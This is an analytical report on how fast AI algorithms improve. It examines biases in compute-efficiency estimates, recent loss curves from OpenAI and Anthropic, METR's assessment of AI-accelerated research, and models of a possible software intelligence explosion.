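Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. To get the rate for data efficiency, Ho and colleagues divide by a scaling exponent of about 0.04, but Whitfill cites controlled experiments that found an exponent of around 0.37. If the experiments are right and nothing else changes, the published rate is about nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not the annual multiple. In the preprint, effective data grow at a rate of 0.9 per year, or 2.5-fold annually. A ninth of that rate is 0.1 per year, or 1.1-fold annually, and efficiency would then take about seven years to double.

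Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, such as the size of the models in the data. With the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, the factor would be seven instead of nine.

Selection probably can't explain the whole gap. A higher exponent means that growth in data explains more of the yearly fall in loss, so less of it is attributed to algorithms. In Whitfill's simplified formula, which considers only data, an exponent of 0.37 would mean that algorithms got worse over time if training sets grew by more than about 12% per year, and they almost certainly grew faster than that. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's note as an argument that estimated progress may be about ten times too high, but the note's main result is that the error can go either way.

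Some later methods reduce this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models within the same family, which holds the algorithms fixed, but their three families contained only 12 models. Mertens and colleagues' regression corrects for lasting differences between developers, but not for a developer that improves its algorithms and changes its compute budget at the same time.

Whitfill also found a bug in the code for Ho and colleagues' study. Epoch AI reports that it didn't change the numbers very much.

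### A formula that fits the past but not the future

The usual model of progress also assumes that capability is the product A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A is 20, both formulas give a capability of 2,000. If A rises to 100, both give 10,000. But if A then rises to 1,000 while compute (T) stays at 100, the usual formula gives 100,000 and the alternative still gives 10,000. Past data can't show which formula is right if A never exceeded T in that period. An estimate can therefore be right about the past and still greatly overstate what better algorithms would achieve if compute stopped growing.

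### Few models, released close together

Estimates based on a fixed level of performance often depend on a handful of models. Errors in the compute figures for those models matter most when the models appeared close together, because the analyst has to extrapolate from a short period to a full year. The table shows the effect of a factor-of-two error in the ratio between two models' compute.

| Time between the models | Error in the annual rate |
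|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096x |
| 3 months | 16x |
| 1 year | 2x |
| 5 years | 1.15x |

The absurd rate of 5^12 per year implied by Grok 4 and GPT-5 arises this way. Similarly, in Scher's data on catch-up progress, Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points on the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, though algorithms didn't improve that much in a week.

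Removing a single model can greatly change the trend estimated at one score level. At 40 points, Scher's fit used six models and gave 16x per year. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates from 9x to 17,000x. At 30 points, the same check gave a narrower range of 14x to 26x. The median across levels is therefore more trustworthy than most of the individual trends.

Errors in compute estimates also tend to raise these rates. The method uses the smallest training run that reached each level, so a model whose compute is underestimated can set a record. Overestimates usually have no effect, but if the compute of the first model to reach a level is overestimated, the later decline looks steeper. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x per year because a couple of models had wrong compute figures.

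Fitting a formula to all the models avoids the worst of these problems, but it still needs a lot of data. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers, they lost about half their sample. The central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

### Which models get into the data

Researchers can study only models that somebody published and tested. Developers rarely publish failed training runs, and they keep the details of many commercial models secret. If the share of failures stayed constant, leaving them out would make every year's algorithms look better but wouldn't change the estimated rate of progress. This selection biases the rate only if it changes over time or depends on compute.

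Which models are included may well depend on compute. A little over half of the models that Ho, Denain and colleagues used meet Epoch AI's definition of a "notable" model. A model can qualify because it cost more than $1 million to train, because more than 5,000 papers cite it, or because it set a record, among other reasons. An expensive model can qualify even if it is mediocre, while a cheap one generally has to be unusually good. This makes compute look less useful than it is, as in the last row of the first table, and pushes estimates of algorithmic progress upwards. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Estimating the value of compute within model families should remove much of it.

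Missing commercial models can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. If an efficient early model is missing, the trend starts from a larger training run and the decline in required compute looks too fast. In Scher's data, GPT-4 is the first model to pass the 5-, 10-, 15- and 20-point levels, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 points but has no compute estimate, so the 5-point trend starts with a much larger run than that level required. If an efficient recent model is missing, the trend ends too high and progress looks too slow.

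### Compute that developers don't disclose

Even for models in the data, outsiders often have to guess the training compute. Scher's main analysis used compute estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely" and gave a median of 16x per year. Using only the confident estimates lowered the median to 13x, and including all estimates, whatever their rating, raised it to 70x.

Undisclosed post-training compute is a larger gap in the data. Suppose post-training's share of total training compute rises from almost nothing to half over three years. An analyst who counts only pretraining would miss half of the newest model's compute and overestimate the total efficiency gain by a factor of two. That is an error of 1.26x per year (2^(1/3)), which would turn a true rate of 3x per year into 3.8x. Leaving out the compute used for distillation and synthetic data has the same effect.

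Estimates based on loss leave out the gains from post-training, so they understate overall progress.

### Models tuned for the test

Developers know which benchmarks customers and competitors look at. If they train models to do well on those tests without improving them as much at real work, test scores overstate progress. Test questions also leak into training data over time, which raises newer models' scores more than older models' scores.

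The size of this bias is unknown, but even a small amount of tuning for tests could matter. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' index, the best models gain about 0.55 units per year, of which about 0.3 come from better algorithms and data. If a tenth of the total gain came from such tuning, the estimated compute saving would fall from about 6x to 4.2x per year. Anson Ho thinks the problem should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who have built forecasts of AI progress, lowered their assumed rates partly for this reason.

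The choice of tests has a similar effect. Recent indices include many tasks in which an agent uses software tools. Older models do badly on these tasks partly because hardly anyone trained models to do them a few years ago. The resulting gap in scores is relevant to estimating how much compute it would take to build today's products with old methods, but it is misleading as a measure of how efficiently models learn in general.

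Test conditions vary too. Ho, Denain and colleagues took many scores from outside sources that had tested different models in different ways. When a model had several scores, they used the highest, which favours models that people have tested often.

### Old methods with poor settings

Experiments avoid most of these problems, but poor settings can make the older method look worse than it is. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers, turning off dropout lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. After subtracting the minimum loss of 1.9, the loss fell from 4.6 to 4.0. With their fitted LSTM exponent of 0.067, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take (4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067), or about 8 times as much compute. If they had left dropout on, the error could have been as large as the entire 7.9x gain they measured for the modern transformer. Other settings could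 still be causing a smaller error of the same kind.

The possible error is smaller for the optimizer. AdamW's measured gain over SGD was 1.67x, so even if a well-tuned SGD would have done as well as AdamW, poor tuning would have inflated the estimate by only that factor.

Unequal tuning can also favour the oldest method, as it did with AlexNet in Hernandez and Brown's comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice of target matters a great deal for image classifiers.

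### Do the estimates confirm each other?

Several estimates are close to 3x per year, but they measure different things, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out for three of them.

| Estimate | Rate per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3x | Pretraining compute for a given loss |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | Training compute for a given time horizon |
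| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4x | Progress shared by all developers on one test, without reasoning models |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 3.2x to 3.3x | Cost of running open models, after adjusting for hardware |
| Anthropic's informal estimate | 3x | Post-training only |

These estimates are hard to reconcile. If pretraining becomes 3x more efficient each year and post-training adds another 3x, the combined gain should be about 9x. Whitfill and colleagues' figure includes some of the post-training gains but is only slightly above 3x. Either one of the estimates is wrong, or the gains overlap a great deal.

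The estimates also share data and assumptions. Several of them use Epoch AI's compute figures, and both the time-horizon study and the capability index depend on the Llama 3.1 models. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the results from that family, which imply much faster progress than the other two families, but found no strong reason to exclude it. If all these models are unusual in the same way, agreement between the studies is only weak evidence that they are right.

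Wide intervals make it easy for estimates to agree. Ho, Denain and colleagues call their central estimate of 6x broadly consistent with earlier work, but their range of 1x to 50x would be consistent with almost any earlier result.

Anson Ho nevertheless argues that it is probably no coincidence that such different approaches all allow for rapid progress. This is a good argument against a rate close to 1x, especially because some of the evidence doesn't depend on a regression. The experiment that crossed old and new recipes with old and new data gave 1.57x per year at small scale, and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gave 2x to 5x. Both are well above the 1.1x that Whitfill's first-pass correction implies. They are much better evidence for a lower limit of roughly 1.5x than for any particular higher number.

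### What would narrow the range

The simplest improvement would be for developers to publish how much compute they used for each model, with separate figures for pretraining, post-training and generating synthetic data. They wouldn't have to reveal their methods. With these figures, researchers could stop guessing how much compute the largest training runs used and begin to measure progress in post-training.

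Rerunning old recipes at larger scale would test the most uncertain extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI attributes the small scale to a lack of compute. At 5 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 5,600 hours on one H100, or around $11,000 at $2 per hour. An LSTM would take longer because it uses the chip less efficiently, and a fair test would need many runs to find good settings. But a hundred runs at $11,000 each would cost about $1.1 million, far less than a leading developer spends on a single model.

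Such experiments would also address Whitfill's criticism, because researchers would decide how much compute each method gets. Where experiments are too expensive, Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed developers' compute but not their algorithms. A delay in chip deliveries might be one.

Finally, researchers could test old and new models on the same newly written text, kept secret so that no developer can train on it. They would need to measure loss per character instead of per token, and developers of closed models would have to provide the probabilities their models assign to the text. This would work best for models that have only been through pretraining, because post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Measuring the rest would take secret benchmarks, run under the same conditions for every model with a fixed limit on compute per answer.

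## Is algorithmic progress speeding up?

The capabilities of the best models have grown faster since 2024, but no public data show that the compute needed for a given result is also falling faster. Faster progress in capabilities can come from better algorithms, more compute, or methods such as reinforcement learning, whose compute outsiders can rarely count. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves covering several years of their models. These curves show progress in pretraining more directly than measures of capability do, but they combine the effects of algorithms and compute.

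### Data up to 2023

Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared rates of progress before and after cutoff years from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong sign of a speed-up.

The test could have detected only a large change in the rate of progress, and might have missed even a doubling in 2019. Few of the models are from before 2017, so an early cutoff leaves little earlier data to compare with later progress. Even for the whole period, the longest halving time in the 95% interval is more than three times the shortest, and splitting the data makes the estimate for each part less certain. The data also end before the first reasoning models, whose gains hardly affect loss anyway.

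### The break in 2024

A capability index does capture those gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. METR's time horizons show a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the release of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

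Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an exception in an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test. The index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its whole history best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, part of the speed-up elsewhere may reflect which skills developers chose to train.

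When a capability index starts rising faster, algorithmic efficiency doesn't necessarily speed up by the same amount. Suppose that capability rises by 0.4 units per year at first and 0.8 later, and that growth in compute contributes 0.25 units in both periods. Better algorithms then contribute 0.15 units at first and 0.55 later. At the average effect of compute that Ho, Denain and colleagues found in the Llama families, the yearly compute saving rises from 2.4x to 26x. But if developers also used far more compute for post-training in the second period, so that compute contributed 0.5 units, algorithms would contribute only 0.3 and the saving would rise to just 6x. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of compute while answering all spread within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated using the index.

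### The laboratories' loss curves

OpenAI's data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by its chief scientist that argues developers should compare their models' loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. The post gives the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

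*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Newer models have gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the falling loss curve as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before then and by 0.156 per year after, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the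 trend.

The loss curve is closer to an early drop, a long plateau and a second drop than to a slow, steady decline that then sped up. At the pre-break rate of 0.022 per year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, slightly less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Over the whole four years, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 per year, so the 2026 rate is about three times the average, compared with seven times the rate before the break.

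Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to Techkoll, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. The two companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes of their curves aren't directly comparable.

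### From loss to compute savings

Converting a fall in loss into a gain from algorithms takes two steps. The first is to calculate the growth in effective compute. If the old method follows a power law, effective compute grows by a factor of

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/p)

where L₁ and L₂ are the old and new losses, E is the minimum possible loss on the test and p is the scaling exponent. The second step is to divide this factor by the growth in actual training compute.

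The table applies this to one year at the faster rate, over which loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.744. The values of E and p are illustrative.

| Minimum loss (E) | Exponent (p) | Growth in effective compute | Gain from algorithms if compute grew 5x | Gain from algorithms if compute grew 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 7x | 1.5x | 0.4x |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 20x | 4x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 27x | 5x | 1.3x |
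| 0.5 | 0.10 | 140x | 28x | 7x |

The same fall in loss is compatible with extremely fast algorithmic progress and with none. A value below 1x would mean that the methods got worse, so the combination of assumptions that produces it is unlikely. To choose between the rows, an analyst would need the pretraining compute of every model on the curve, including any compute used to generate synthetic data or train teacher models. They would also need several runs of an older recipe at different scales, tested on the same code, to estimate E and p.

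The plateau is equally ambiguous. A developer that matches GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute has made a tenfold algorithmic gain without lowering its loss. During the plateau, OpenAI focused on post-training smaller models such as GPT-5. Pretraining algorithms may therefore have improved steadily, with the gains used to reduce compute until 2025 and to lower loss from 2026.

Developers probably have the data to settle this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish data on it. Comparing each recipe with its recent predecessor at nearly the same scale would mostly avoid counting the growing gains from older innovations as new progress.

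### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data, and that the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same code into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token of a model that predicted the code equally well would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, which is as much as loss fell in two years under the earlier trend.

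The tokenizer change could hide real improvement during the plateau and make the later fall look more sudden. But it happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell within 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The small sample matters less when comparing models than when measuring any one of them, because every model is tested on the same text. Newer models may also have lower loss simply because they trained on more code of the kind OpenAI writes. Anthropic's curve, which uses different data, also shows a break, so OpenAI's is less likely to be purely an artefact. But Anthropic's break is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the size of OpenAI's.

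Renewed growth in compute is a more plausible explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved its technical problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large training run, which typically takes three or four months.

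GPT-4.5's position on the curve supports this account. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, a year before the break, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. The first part of the fall in 2026 therefore took OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with an unusually large model. If GPT-5.5 needed much less compute than GPT-4.5, reaching that level again is algorithmic progress, but if it needed about as much, the improvement over GPT-5.2 may be mostly a return to larger runs.

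It is harder to see how AI systems could have helped cause this break. Training takes long enough that the developers of a model released around March 2026 must have chosen most of its methods by the end of 2025. AI assistance could have contributed more to later models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects a possible burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. That forecast is weak evidence that AI had already caused the break.

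These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different paths for the loss curve. Once a backlog of research and unused chips runs out, loss should fall more slowly again. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast decline should continue as long as the assistance does. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which is happening.

### Loss and capability broke at different times

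If pretraining suddenly improved seven times as fast, capability scores might also rise faster. But Techkoll reports that, according to a METR note of December 5, 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026. METR's index is part of the capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The note's hypothesis is that a benchmark score, unlike loss, also depends on how well a model uses a long series of tokens to work towards an answer, and that reinforcement learning can improve this skill with almost no effect on loss. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between loss and this skill. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

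On this view, OpenAI's capabilities rose during the plateau mainly because its models learned to reason, and in 2026 better pretraining drove part of the rise. Total progress could then have been fairly smooth even though each source was uneven. The hypothesis fits the facts well, but its authors devised it after seeing the mismatch, and METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. If the hypothesis is right, neither curve alone is a good measure of algorithmic progress.

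### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

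METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this and thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025.

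Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also concerns capabilities, so it includes the effect of any faster growth in compute and doesn't measure how much less compute Anthropic needs for a fixed result.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR, but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In a companion paper, *Review of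 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the figures are close to the policy's threshold of a doubling. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. Whether this counts as a doubling due to AI depends on how strictly one reads the policy, and the uncertainty in both the speedup and AI's share of it is much larger than the gap between 1.7 and 2.

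### Did reinforcement learning arrive late at Anthropic?

Large-scale reinforcement learning is a competing explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) separates the capability trends of OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2024 acceleration appears only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend accelerated in late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If AI-assisted research had caused a second doubling, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. On this account, Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier.

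The smaller figure of 1.4 times for all developers fits this account, since one company catching up speeds up the whole field less than it speeds up that company. The account also fits Kaplan's statement, reported by Techkoll, that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the capability index but almost no change in loss.

This explanation is difficult to reconcile with the timing. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, in February 2025, well before the company's trend changed. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic's reinforcement learning must not have become large enough to matter until months later. That is possible, but confirming it would take compute figures that Anthropic hasn't made public. METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

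Model size may explain another part of the break. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, fits the data well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, but dprkay's fit includes both a jump and a steeper slope. Larger models usually take more compute to train, so better algorithms may have contributed little to the jump. The fit depends on dprkay's guess that one unnamed model in the graph belongs to the Mythos family.

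## How fast will algorithms improve in the future?

Forecasters mainly estimate future algorithmic progress by extending the past trend, modeling how research effort produces better algorithms, or estimating how much improvement is possible at all. Their results differ enormously. Progress may slow if developers increase their compute more slowly, but if AI systems take over the research, efficiency might improve by a factor of thousands within a year or two.

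### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that the current rate continues. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithms improve 3x per year, a developer could match its performance five years later with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10x per year, it would take 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 400 times less than at 3x.

Extending a trend also assumes that its causes continue, and past progress came while compute and research staff were growing quickly. Whitfill and colleagues considered how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. If growth in training compute fell from 4x to 2x per year, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14 months. If algorithms instead kept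 improving at the old rate, the horizon would double every 9.5 months.

One estimate, based on OpenAI's projections of its own compute, is that agents will complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The model behind this estimate assumes that software alone can't produce runaway progress, so the result isn't evidence against that possibility.

### Returns to research

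Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers or smarter ones, which would then find even better algorithms. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind that needs no additional chips.

Whether it happens depends largely on the returns to research:

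r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

The ratio r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Research input means all the research done so far. If yearly research grows exponentially, the total grows at the same rate, so analysts often use growth in staff. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, staff at leading developers has grown about 2.4x per year since late 2022, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. If efficiency grows 3x per year, its logarithmic rate is 1.10, and r is 1.10/0.86, or about 1.3.

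Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the amount of research per month is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the previous one. If r is above 1, efficiency more than doubles each time total research doubles, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, efficiency less than doubles, so the next doubling takes longer. The table shows the results if the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

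| r | Second doubling of efficiency | Fourth doubling | Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 32 months | 340 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 6.7 months | 8 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 2 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1.4 months | 1.1 years |

Forecasters call the outcome a fizzle if r is below 1, although an r of 0.8 would still allow years of fast progress. If r stayed above 1, the formula would eventually give infinite efficiency, after about 19 months for an r of 1.5. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as the best improvements ran out.

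### Published estimates of r

Most central estimates of r are close to 1, and most of the ranges include 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists their results alongside those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Forethought, and adds a new estimate.

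| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Doubling times in several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

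The estimate of r depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. With staff growing 2.4x per year, r is above 1 only if algorithms improve by more than 2.4x per year. Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that existing estimates use a rate of 3x per year, while his own best guess is now 10x. In the formula above, this change about doubles r, from 1.3 to 2.7, because the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3. That is less than the "several-fold" increase Ho expects, but it still puts r well above 1. If progress reached 10x per year only recently, though, comparing that rate with staff growth over a longer period would give the wrong value of r.

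*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a second condition, that AI systems must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks that only humans can do will hold up the rest. Cheaper AI labour isn't enough, because any number of first-year students might not equal one outstanding researcher. Using METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks, the paper estimates that AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining human-only work each time the horizon doubles. It puts the return on this kind of progress at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

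In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Its more useful finding is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

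### Does growing compute inflate r?

Ho also gives a reason to think the estimates are too high. Some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so part of past progress came from growing training compute and not from new research. The usual calculation counts all of it as the result of research. In a software intelligence explosion, training compute would stay nearly constant, so this source of progress would mostly disappear.

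The effect could be large. If staff grew 2.4x per year, Forethought's gains for 2017 to 2025 imply an r of about 1.4 with growing compute (a 21,400x gain) and about 0.7 with fixed compute (a 155x gain). This comparison is rough because the staff figures begin in late 2022.

Davidson accepts that the bias exists, but replied in November 2026 that it is probably small in the companies' own data. A comparison between the methods of 2017 and 2025 includes eight years in which growing compute made old innovations more valuable. A company that compares each model with its predecessor includes a year or less. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers:

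1. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. In 2026, it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The measured gain is therefore 10^26/(3 × 10^25), or about 3.3x.
3. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company considers a smaller model trained with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

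The corrected gain is about three-quarters of the original on a logarithmic scale. With the same growth in staff, r would fall from 1.4 to 1.1.

In this example, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8. That is less than the 2.4x for transformers over LSTMs, but more than the 1.1x that Chen and colleagues found for adding layers during training. If most recent innovations are like adding layers, the correction would lower r by only about 4%.

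Davidson's argument is convincing for progress measured over short intervals. But he is guessing that companies measure progress over short intervals, and estimates from public data often cover many years. Ho's objection therefore still applies to much of the published evidence, even if it matters less for the companies' private numbers.

Short intervals also don't show whether researchers would keep finding good ideas at fixed compute. Forethought suggests that larger training runs reveal improvements that are invisible at smaller scales. If so, researchers might run out of ideas at today's scale, but there might be many more to find in an explosion that began once training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP. Ho notes that the objection may also apply less to improvements in data, and that better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might be enough to drive an explosion.

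### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and in an explosion this compute would be roughly fixed too. Cotra uses a simple model in which it matters as much as labour:

research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With fixed compute, quadrupling AI labour only doubles research output, so r would have to be above 2 for an explosion. This may be too pessimistic, because more efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips.

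Evidence from past innovations is mixed. A team at the University of Chicago reports in an Epoch AI article that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, some ideas would have seemed useless in small models. Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason, for instance, would probably have been a waste of time.

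*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), however, found that about half of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could have been developed under a limit as strict as GPT-2's training compute or eight H100 chips. The two findings are compatible because Barnett counted innovations, while the Chicago team looked at the most important ones. Research limited to small experiments might find many improvements but miss one as important as the transformer.

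Direct estimates of how well labour can replace experiment compute range from no substitution to easy substitution, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper's simulations leave out the experiment-compute bottleneck, which is one reason its 49% figure could be too high.

### Dividing research among many workers

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. If progress grows with the square root of the number of workers, a hundred times as many AI researchers would make only ten times as much progress. Naam (2026) doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

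Historical estimates of r already include some duplication of research effort, because human research teams were also growing, so subtracting it again would count it twice. But past teams grew two- or threefold per year, while the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold in months, so duplication could become much worse.

Faster workers avoid part of the problem. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up from AI to researchers experiencing ten days for every day outside, which is much more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved its current acceleration by hiring, no matter how many people it hired. But even very fast researchers would have to wait for a training run that takes months.

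### Can AI do the research?

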